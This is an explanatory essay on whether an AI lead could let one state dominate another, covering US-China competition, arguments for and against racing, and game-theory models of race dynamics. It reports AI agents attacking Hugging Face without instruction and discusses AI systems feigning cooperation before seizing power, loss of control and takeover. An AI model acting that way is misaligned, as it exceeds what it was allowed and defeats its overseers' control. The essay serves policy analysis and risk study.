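# How AI could let one state overpower another, and what competition between states does to AI safety

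## What a decisive AI advantage would be, and who is competing for one

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and officials have asked whether a state with a large lead in AI could take control of another country or defeat it by force, even a country with nuclear weapons. They have also asked whether the competition leads states and their companies to take less care with AI.

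Whether states believe AI could let one of them overpower the others affects how much risk they will take to get ahead. A government that expects only a modest gain from finishing first has little reason to run large risks, but one that expects the winner to dominate everyone else may accept a great deal of risk, since it could lose its independence by finishing second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat the belief that the winner will dominate as part of what makes a competition a race. They point out that nobody runs a GDP race, because growth has no finish line. If AI never lets the leader dominate the rest, a country that falls behind may eventually catch up, so losing is much less frightening.

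Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the racers' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose each of two states scores 3 if neither races. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 2. Whatever its rival does, a state scores more by racing (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and end with 2 instead of 3. Only the order of the numbers matters. The most important is the 0 for a state that holds back while its rival wins. If that state could always catch up later, its score might well be above 2, and racing would no longer be the best reply to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go on to dispute the whole picture, but it fairly explains why the case for racing depends so heavily on the belief that a win would be decisive.

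### A decisive advantage and an ordinary military edge

A lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals, by force or by threat, is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". The actor could be a state, a company, or an AI system that has escaped its makers' control.

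World domination is hard to achieve, and the technology it requires changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner may need to be safe from every possible attack by others, now or later. The United States and Russia, for example, can each destroy the other but cannot dictate to it.

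History has no clear example of a decisive advantage. Under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, readers debated two candidates. The first was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men, though objectors replied that the Spaniards also had epidemics, hostages and many local allies. The second was the United States in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb and might have used it to subdue the Soviet Union. One reader replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing, so the loss of a few more cities would hardly have defeated it. These are amateur exchanges, and nobody can test what would have happened. Still, the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and did not come to rule the world, though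 it never tried to.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. A state with the lower level, "subnuclear dominance", could subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure and a new generation of drones. A state with the higher level, a "strategic monopoly", could also defeat a rival's nuclear forces, perhaps by tracking its submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down the missiles it fired. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and subnuclear dominance would be enough to defeat any of them that lacks a nuclear-armed ally.

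Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI could give its first developer the higher level only if two conditions hold. First, the jump in military capability must be very fast. Otherwise, rivals could build their own systems and keep up, or see the danger in time and interfere with the project. Second, the technology must undermine nuclear retaliation, and undermining it only partly would help little. They write that the United States might ultimately win an all-out war with China but does not start one because it will not risk losing even one major city.

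How a state would use AI to gain such a position is much less clear than the definition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions whether cyberattacks would be enough and whether a state could succeed without violence, through propaganda and very skilled persuasion. It also raises an economic route, in which AI systems that can replace human workers give their owner a lead in output, which it later uses to gain control.

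### The kinds of AI at issue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a stricter definition, in which the system must match the most competent humans in every cognitive field and pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

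An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI does the research that improves AI, and the improved systems do that research faster. The same loop could run through chip design and the building of chip factories. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the view that whoever first automates AI research pulls away from everyone else at an increasing rate, so even a small lead could become impossible to close.

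Experts do not rule this out. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey is old for this field, and its answers were guesses. Sceptics reply that even the best ideas still have to go through procurement, production and adoption into everyday practice, which faster thinking alone does not speed up.

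Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Those intentions can be bad, and an aggressor's AI system is a better weapon if it is perfectly aligned. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they built. It might happen suddenly, if a system that had seemed cooperative seized power, or slowly, if people handed over one task after another until they could not take them back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the slow version could happen even if every system did what its users wanted.

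Amadori and colleagues find that people who think the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the world and people who think superintelligence will lead to human extinction largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become. The two groups disagree about whether the operators will be able to control it.

### Terms from nuclear strategy

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Suppose a state builds a missile shield over its cities. Its neighbor's missiles become a weaker deterrent, so the neighbor builds more of them, and the first state now faces a larger arsenal than before, even though neither wanted to attack. The problem is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. This is true of AI, because the data center that trains a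 model for drug discovery can also train one for planning a war.

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and then answer with a devastating nuclear strike. Submarines are the clearest example. An attacker might destroy every airfield and missile silo on land, but it cannot target a submarine it cannot find, so the crew could still fire back. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), uses submarines to show what faster science could do. In its hypothetical scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines is first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the level planners expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's service life. The scenario is not based on a forecast, but militaries plan submarines over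 decades and have no practice in planning against a century of research in each decade.

A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's weapons, here its nuclear forces, to prevent retaliation. A state that fears one may adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing its nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed on the ground but makes a false alarm far more dangerous. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and they expect some leaders to think the same way about a rival's AI.

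Agreements could ease these fears if each side could verify that the other was keeping its word. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but AI is harder to count, Rendall and colleagues observe, and existing measures of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same facts and each conclude that it was ahead.

### Who is competing in December 2026

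*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two races, both with hardly any regulation. One is among around five companies, of which "perhaps just two" matter, and the other is between the two superpowers. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. People still direct the work, but this is at least the beginning of the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion would need.

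The leading labs also have stronger models than they have released, so outsiders see only part of the American lead. Foreign governments have to guess at the rest, and in a security dilemma they tend to assume the worst.

A lead in AI models does not by itself give a state a lead in power. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security, many of whom said the deciding factor is adoption, meaning whether armed forces can work AI into their doctrine and operations. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb the technology to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

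Observers disagree about whether the two states are racing toward superintelligence in particular. Official American statements suggest that they are. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a program to acquire AGI, on the scale of the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States leads China "by a lot", as MeriTalk reported in *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Rendall and colleagues, writing at about the same time, judged that China did not yet appear bent on such a race. If they are right, the United States is ahead and pushing harder for superintelligence than China, which is pursuing a different goal.

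Trump's wording needs care because the American government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. An executive order of September 29, 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The full text, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the definition that American law already had for AI. That definition, as the legal summary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* on Mondaq explains, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, so it would include a program that recommends films.

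The difference affects what official policy statements cover. On September 23 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects any global scheme of control for superintelligence. That would apply only to future technology if he used the word as Bostrom does, but the administration's definition covers AI that people already use. The order gave Kratsios sixty days to propose a new legal definition, so the official meaning may change.

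### Four positions

People who have thought about a decisive AI advantage draw very different conclusions from it.

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2024 that democracies should get to powerful AI first and use it to secure military superiority, since the alternative is to live under an authoritarian state that did.
- Katzke and Futerman answer that a race for superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because any technology powerful enough to be worth racing for would also invite war, risk escaping control and concentrate power at home.
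- Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance and so hold back from making one.
- Others expect no decisive lead at all, because AI will spread too widely, or run into too many countermeasures, for one state to prevail over the rest.

The camps overlap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing and also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, while Hendrycks and colleagues agree with the racers about what superintelligence could do but reject racing. Much therefore depends on how far a lead could grow before others caught up, and on whether the leader could ever threaten a rival's nuclear forces. Even if it could not, a state might still take over another country's institutions before or instead of attacking it, and nuclear weapons might offer little protection against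 that. The disagreement over whether to win the race or stop it depends on how much racing reduces safety. Deterrence and negotiated restraint both require one state to know what another is building, and it is uncertain how well any state can.

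## The case for winning the race

The argument for racing goes as follows.

1. Superintelligence may come soon, perhaps within a few years.
2. Whoever has it first could dominate everyone else.
3. An authoritarian winner would be worse than a democratic one, and its rule might be permanent.
4. Rivals will go on building superintelligence whatever the democracies do.
5. So the democracies should get there first.

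A government can accept the conclusion without being certain of the premises. If it saw a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would give its owner control of the world, it might go to great lengths to keep the technology out of a dictator's hands. But the argument depends on every premise. For example, if rivals would stop when the democracies did, no state would need to win the race.

The argument also assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built. Its best-known defenders admit that this is uncertain, but they argue that a state with a long lead has time to make its AI safe, which it would not have if a rival were close behind.

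### Aschenbrenner's argument and Amodei's entente

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the whole case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could do a century of military research in less than a decade. He used the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a lead in such research would matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30.

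Aschenbrenner thought such a lead would be decisive even against a nuclear power, because the leader could find the other state's submarines, sabotage its missiles with tiny drones and shoot down any it still launched. The Gulf War is not evidence that a lead would be decisive against a nuclear power, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner feared an authoritarian winner largely because of what superintelligence could do inside a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Robots built to obey would do neither, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent, so a dictatorship with these tools might never fall. He wrote that he did not know what the right values were, but that he trusted democracies because they can correct their mistakes.

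When Aschenbrenner wrote, a full Chinese effort to build AGI was still a forecast. He thought China could catch up by building power stations and data centers faster than the United States, and by stealing American algorithms or finished models. His expectations for Chinese chipmaking look too high so far. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs have still stayed within months of the American ones. Anthropic attributes this to talented researchers, smuggled chips, data centers rented abroad and "distillation", in which a lab trains its model on answers collected from a stronger one. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in this explanation, but it does fit Aschenbrenner's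 warning about theft.

Aschenbrenner had little hope for a treaty. He argued that American and Soviet arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could overpower the other by secretly building more. With superintelligence, a few months of secret work might let one side overpower the other, and each would expect the other to try.

He wanted a lead of about two years instead. A state only two months ahead could not stop for anything, but with two years it could "cash in" part of the lead, for instance by waiting six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or by moving a large share of its computers from making AI more capable to making it safe. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would get a promise of noninterference and a share in the peaceful benefits, and in return would accept safety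 rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, and called it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, much as the American program Atoms for Peace shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the coalition would isolate the rest until they were better off giving up the contest. Amodei called this his best current guess and hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the kind of advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

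In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the plan fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests, whatever one thinks of its ethics. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in the rest of Amodei's argument. He asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer matter.

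### What the two have said since

Both essays are more than two years old. Aschenbrenner went into investing, and his AI fund manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University, which assigns his essay as course reading.

Amodei has revised his view twice in public. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, living in a data center. He thought that if one country's military owned them and no other country had anything similar, a war would be like one between humans and mice. He still considered it impossible to stop the technology, because the method for building it is simple and nobody could make authoritarian states stop. But he thought the democracies could hold those states back for a few years by denying them chips, and use the extra time to build AI more carefully.

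By September, Amodei (2026) was calling for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer without being asked to. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he again rejected a pause, arguing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

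His company, Anthropic, has also moved away from the idea of a single victory. It wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, but it objects to "race" because the word suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. This view is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's, and it makes a lead harder to use for safety, because if the contest never ends, a state that gives up a year of its lead has to win that year back.

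### The official version

In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The plan relies on private companies, subject to fewer regulations, and on exporting American AI so that other countries come to depend on it.

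In early 2025, David Sacks, who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that no American should accept falling behind China in AI and letting it take the economic and military gains. A month later, he warned that needless regulation would let China win. *Beyond human control* (2025), a magazine feature, records both remarks and describes the fear of losing the lead to China as the main influence on the US government's approach to AI.

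Trump went further in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported in *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* that he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on social media, called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax", and said a strong and smart president was the only protection the country needed against runaway AI. He also argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States. He had support from commentators such as Elliot Leavy, who wrote *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

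Trump and Sacks reach the same conclusion as Aschenbrenner, but they leave out much of his reasoning. Sacks spoke of economic and military gains but not of permanent subjection. Neither mentions the plan to use the lead for safety, which was Aschenbrenner's answer to the danger that the winner would lose control of its own AI.

The belief that rivals will not stop may also help make it true that they won't. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the EA Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's story about national security helps create the dangerous race it describes. China's aims are hard to read. In public, Chinese officials stress using AI across the economy more than reaching the frontier, but American officials told the Los Angeles Times of Chinese-linked attempts to steal or copy the best American models. A defender of racing can answer that the United States should not stake its independence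 on a guess about what Beijing wants. That is a fair reason to stay ahead of China, but it does not show how far ahead the United States should be or how much risk it should take to get there.

### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

Suppose the United States is 24 months ahead, and a two-month lead is enough to win. It could then spend up to 22 months on safety and still win. But the government cannot be sure of either number. Chinese labs have secrets too, and a single theft could wipe out the lead. A careful government would keep some months in reserve in case it was wrong, and the more it feared losing, the more it would keep. In practice the American lead is a matter of months, which leaves little time for safety. Sweta Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei concedes that the size of the lead limits how far the democracies can slow down.

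A country's lead is also different from a company's. An American lab might be a year ahead of every Chinese lab but only a month ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it stopped for two months, that competitor would overtake it, though the United States would still be ahead of China. Amodei wants democracies to solve this by setting the same legal rules for all their companies. But he wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest rules Anthropic had asked for, because there was so much money to be made.

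Trump's position is discouraging, because he says both that the United States is well ahead and that it must not slow down. If a president will not slow down with a lead he believes is large, a larger one may not change his mind. His administration did shift a little over the summer of 2026, when it came to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times.

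Defenders reply that a lead at least gives a country the choice. "You cannot do safety from second place," Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said that September. They add that American labs take more care than Chinese ones. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards. A model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek went along with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and these figures concern misuse by customers, so they are weak evidence of whether a lab could control a superintelligence.

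Amodei also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission. That is the company's own account, and a government that fears a foreign rival may act differently. Still, Anthropic is probably right that a state with a rival close behind will not slow down, though there is much less evidence that a state far ahead will slow down.

### Could a lead bring a settlement without war?

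Aschenbrenner's deal would come when China could see that it was going to lose. He knew this would be a dangerous time. In a footnote, he wrote that everyone behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centers in the short period before it pulled away for good. He hoped an early and generous offer would prevent this. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, another EA Forum essay, describes a hypothetical state that would rather go to war than submit to a rival's totalitarian AI. Katzke and Futerman make the risk of war a central part of their case against racing.

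China might also not believe the offer. Once the American advantage was decisive, nothing would force the United States to keep its promise of noninterference, and what defenders of racing have written gives China reasons to distrust that promise. In 2024 Amodei hoped that AI which no dictator could block would help dissidents bring down repressive governments. In 2026 he supported helping the democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He may be right to want both, but the Chinese Communist Party could hardly see them as noninterference.

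Aschenbrenner replies that a similar bargain has worked before. The United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they agreed not to build nuclear weapons. But that bargain restrained countries that did not have the bomb, while the Soviet Union and China kept theirs. It never got the strongest rival to accept permanent inferiority, which a settlement over superintelligence would have to do.

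Beijing's public response has so far been hostile. After Amodei's September essay, the Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called his proposals a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Specialists who spoke to the Los Angeles Times disagreed about what China would do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought China was becoming more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought it a "huge leap" to assume that Beijing would want to negotiate, especially from a weaker position. If Chan is right, a lead does help to start talks, though agreeing to talk about AI accidents is a much smaller step than agreeing to stop competing.

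### Could the winner become a dictatorship?

Superintelligence would be useful to a president who wanted to become a dictator for the same reasons it would be useful to a foreign dictator. Aschenbrenner recognized that a president might be tempted to use it this way, and hoped that the American system of divided power would prevent it. But that system has always relied partly on people being able to refuse orders, as soldiers can when a president tells them to fire on a crowd.

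Amodei took this danger more seriously in 2026 than he had in 2024. In his list of those who might misuse AI to seize power, he put democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies fourth. His main fear was that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He noted that some democracies were already losing their safeguards. Trump, by contrast, has claimed that the country needs only a strong and smart president, which makes one person's character the safeguard.

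Defenders such as Amodei reply that AI-enabled repression may be the default outcome in China, while in a democracy someone would first have to defeat the courts, the legislature and the voters. This is a good reason to prefer a democratic winner, but a weaker reason to want any single winner, because a dictatorship that took over the leading country would have no foreign rival able to resist it. Amodei would therefore arm the democracies within limits, banning domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright and having branches of government other than the executive help oversee autonomous weapons. Legislators would have to set these limits before the weapons were ready, because afterward they would be trying to take the weapons away from whoever commanded them.

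## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a war started by a rival that wants to stop the project, loss of control of the AI, and a dictatorship in the winning country. A state would have to escape all three to gain anything from winning. They call the race a trap in their paper's title because the beliefs that make racing look necessary also make each danger worse.

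Critics of racing accept two of its supporters' assumptions for the sake of argument. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments know this, act rationally and care above all about survival. The case for racing needs both assumptions, because rivals that didn't know about the advantage would not be racing.

### How the dangers follow

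If China believes that an American project will soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it has a strong reason to attack the project first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centers that it hopes will not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, and none of them supports racing. China might not have realized what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to. The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project of this size would need huge data centers and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but then the two countries would be almost level, and neither would have any time to spare for safety.

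Theft creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can copy American models, the United States funds a lead it does not keep. Even the Manhattan Project's secrets leaked to the Soviet Union. If American security is good enough to stop the spies, China loses its peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues list being overtaken as the first of three risks of a race, before triggering a war and losing control. At most one state can win, and it may not be the one that started the race.

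The argument about war is weaker than it looks, because a government such as China's might think superintelligence likely enough to spend heavily on it, but not likely enough to risk a nuclear war over. Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts. They expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. But they also describe ways a race could lead to war even if no state attacks to stop a rival's project. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that hackers had already crippled its forces. A state that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would also raise the stakes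 there.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) debate whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain years before AGI or from the race itself. Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating could make relations between the powers more stable, while Miles Brundage thinks unrestrained competition invites disaster. A short period of uncertainty does sound better than a long one, but on the racers' own assumptions it would end with one side able to dominate the other, the outcome the loser would have fought to prevent.

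Katzke and Futerman argue that people are more likely to lose control of a superintelligence if the racers are right about its power, though they do not estimate how likely. A decisive advantage probably takes a very sudden jump in ability. In such a jump, methods that controlled last month's system may fail on this month's, and researchers have hardly any time to find new ones. Losing control would also do more damage, because an AI system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

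The argument about democracy is similar, since a more powerful AI system would also be more useful to a would-be dictator at home. Racing makes this worse because the project has to be quick and secret, so the public has no say in how the system works or who controls it. Citizens of a democracy have good reason to worry about this, but their president may worry less because he or she is one of the few people who would gain from it.

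### Less time for safety

Racers often argue that researchers can learn to align powerful AI only by studying powerful AI, so slowing down would delay safety work as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI a developer could build safely with the most capable AI it has actually built. Safety research raises the first level, and ordinary AI research raises the second. Tests can show that the developer is about to build something it cannot make safe, but this helps only if the developer can stop. A developer in a race has strong reasons not to.

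Racing also shortens the time researchers have with each generation of models. If it doubles the pace of development, a model they could have studied for a year is out of date in six months. Researchers get stronger models sooner, but they have done less safety work by the time each one arrives. AI systems could do some of that work, but competition would push developers to use most of them to make AI more capable.

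A state that won the race and solved alignment might still not be safe, because alignment would deal with only one of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. Perfectly aligned AI could still serve a tyrant or frighten a rival into attacking. It could also cause one disruption after another until society broke down, or gradually take over so much of people's work that they lost their influence. Preventing these things takes laws, treaties and working institutions, which nobody can speed up at will.

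### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

A state could accept all this and still race if the race were a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether it is one depends on how likely a state thinks it is to lose control of the AI it builds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a model.

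Suppose a state scores 100 if it wins and −100 if its rival wins. If whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, both states score −900. If neither builds superintelligence, both score 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The chance of losing control is the same whether one state races or both do.

If the chance of losing control is 5%, a state that races alone scores 50 on average, which is 95% of 100 minus 5% of 900. The same arithmetic gives the other scores. Each number is the average score of the state whose choices are on the left.

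| 5% chance of losing control | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −140 |
| **Race** | 50 | −45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives the higher score in both columns, so both states race and get −45, although both could have had 0. But if the chance of losing control is 20%, the scores are these:

| 20% chance of losing control | Rival holds back | Rival races |
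|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −260 |
| **Race** | −100 | −180 |

A state now does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, since even an unopposed racer loses 100 on average. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race. So there are two stable outcomes, and both states prefer the one in which neither races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and game theorists also call it a stag hunt. Grace (2026) writes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

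With these numbers, the game changes when the chance of losing control reaches 10%, because a lone racer's expected gain and expected loss are then both 90. In general, the threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from losing control, here 100 divided by 1,000. If losing control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% chance is enough to turn the game into one of trust. If the harm and the value are equally large, the threshold is 50%.

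The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their own estimates restraint could be stable. But people also disagree about the value of winning. One reader objected that the winner might get to shape the whole future, which could be as good as extinction would be bad, and that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age. The author answered that most people in government are not thinking about life extension. That is probably true for now, but an ambitious ruler could still value victory so highly that the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma even at quite a high risk of takeover.

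Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end with a game of trust, but they reach it by adjusting the scores directly. They start with the racers' prisoner's dilemma, in which a state left behind scores 0. They cut the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, which still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. Then they cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a win might not be decisive. Racing alone now scores the same as mutual restraint, but a state still never does worse by racing. Finally, they raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, and only then does a state do better by holding back when its rival holds back. So their result depends on cooperation bringing real benefits, which is harder to show than the dangers of a race.

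The 10% threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival, even though fear of losing drives the race. That fear does affect how much a state has to trust its rival. In the 20% table, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If the harm from losing were 300 instead of 100, that figure would rise to 62%.

Katzke and Futerman argue that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. In their example, mutual restraint scores 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. A state with those scores should hold back even if it thinks its rival is only 12% likely to do the same. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final scores, that likelihood would need to be a little over 33%. All these scores are illustrations, so we cannot use them to work out how good the checks would really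 have to be.

### RAND's version of the game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar threshold with different assumptions. In their model, one of two states will certainly build AGI. Each government chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The first state to build AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a benefit B from using it later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both states' payoffs by c.

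If its rival stays at the baseline, a state that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. On average it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from this but loses c to the added danger. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, both states can stay at the baseline and neither has a reason to accelerate alone. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, accelerating gains a state 20. The states will then race if c is 15, but can hold back if c is 25. Once one state has accelerated, however, both lose c whatever the other does, so the other always does better by accelerating too.

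States that hold back in RAND's model still build AGI, only more carefully. This is a much smaller concession than in the LessWrong model, where holding back means not building superintelligence at all. A government that would never give up AGI might still agree to build it more carefully.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and AI brings ordinary benefits in the meantime. If each state would respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating permanently, restraint can last, provided that AGI seems far off and both states gain more from careful development than from a mutual race. If AGI may arrive in the next round, a state that accelerates could reach it before its rival can retaliate. So restraint may be hardest to maintain just before AGI arrives, when it would matter most.

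Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also written for RAND, models a contest in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest version both do, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Repeated rounds can help restraint in the earlier RAND model, but they make Root's contest worse, as do new weapons and the possibility of striking first. Cooperation could become possible once Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI. In both models, fear of a shared disaster makes cooperation more likely.

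### A rival that does not fear losing control

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks, an assumption they list among their model's limits. If the governments disagree, one confident government can be enough to start a race that the other wants to avoid. For example, if the American government puts the chance of losing control at 20% and the Chinese government puts it at 5%, China will race whatever the United States does, as the 5% table shows. If the United States knows this, it has to choose between −260 for holding back and −180 for racing, so it races too.

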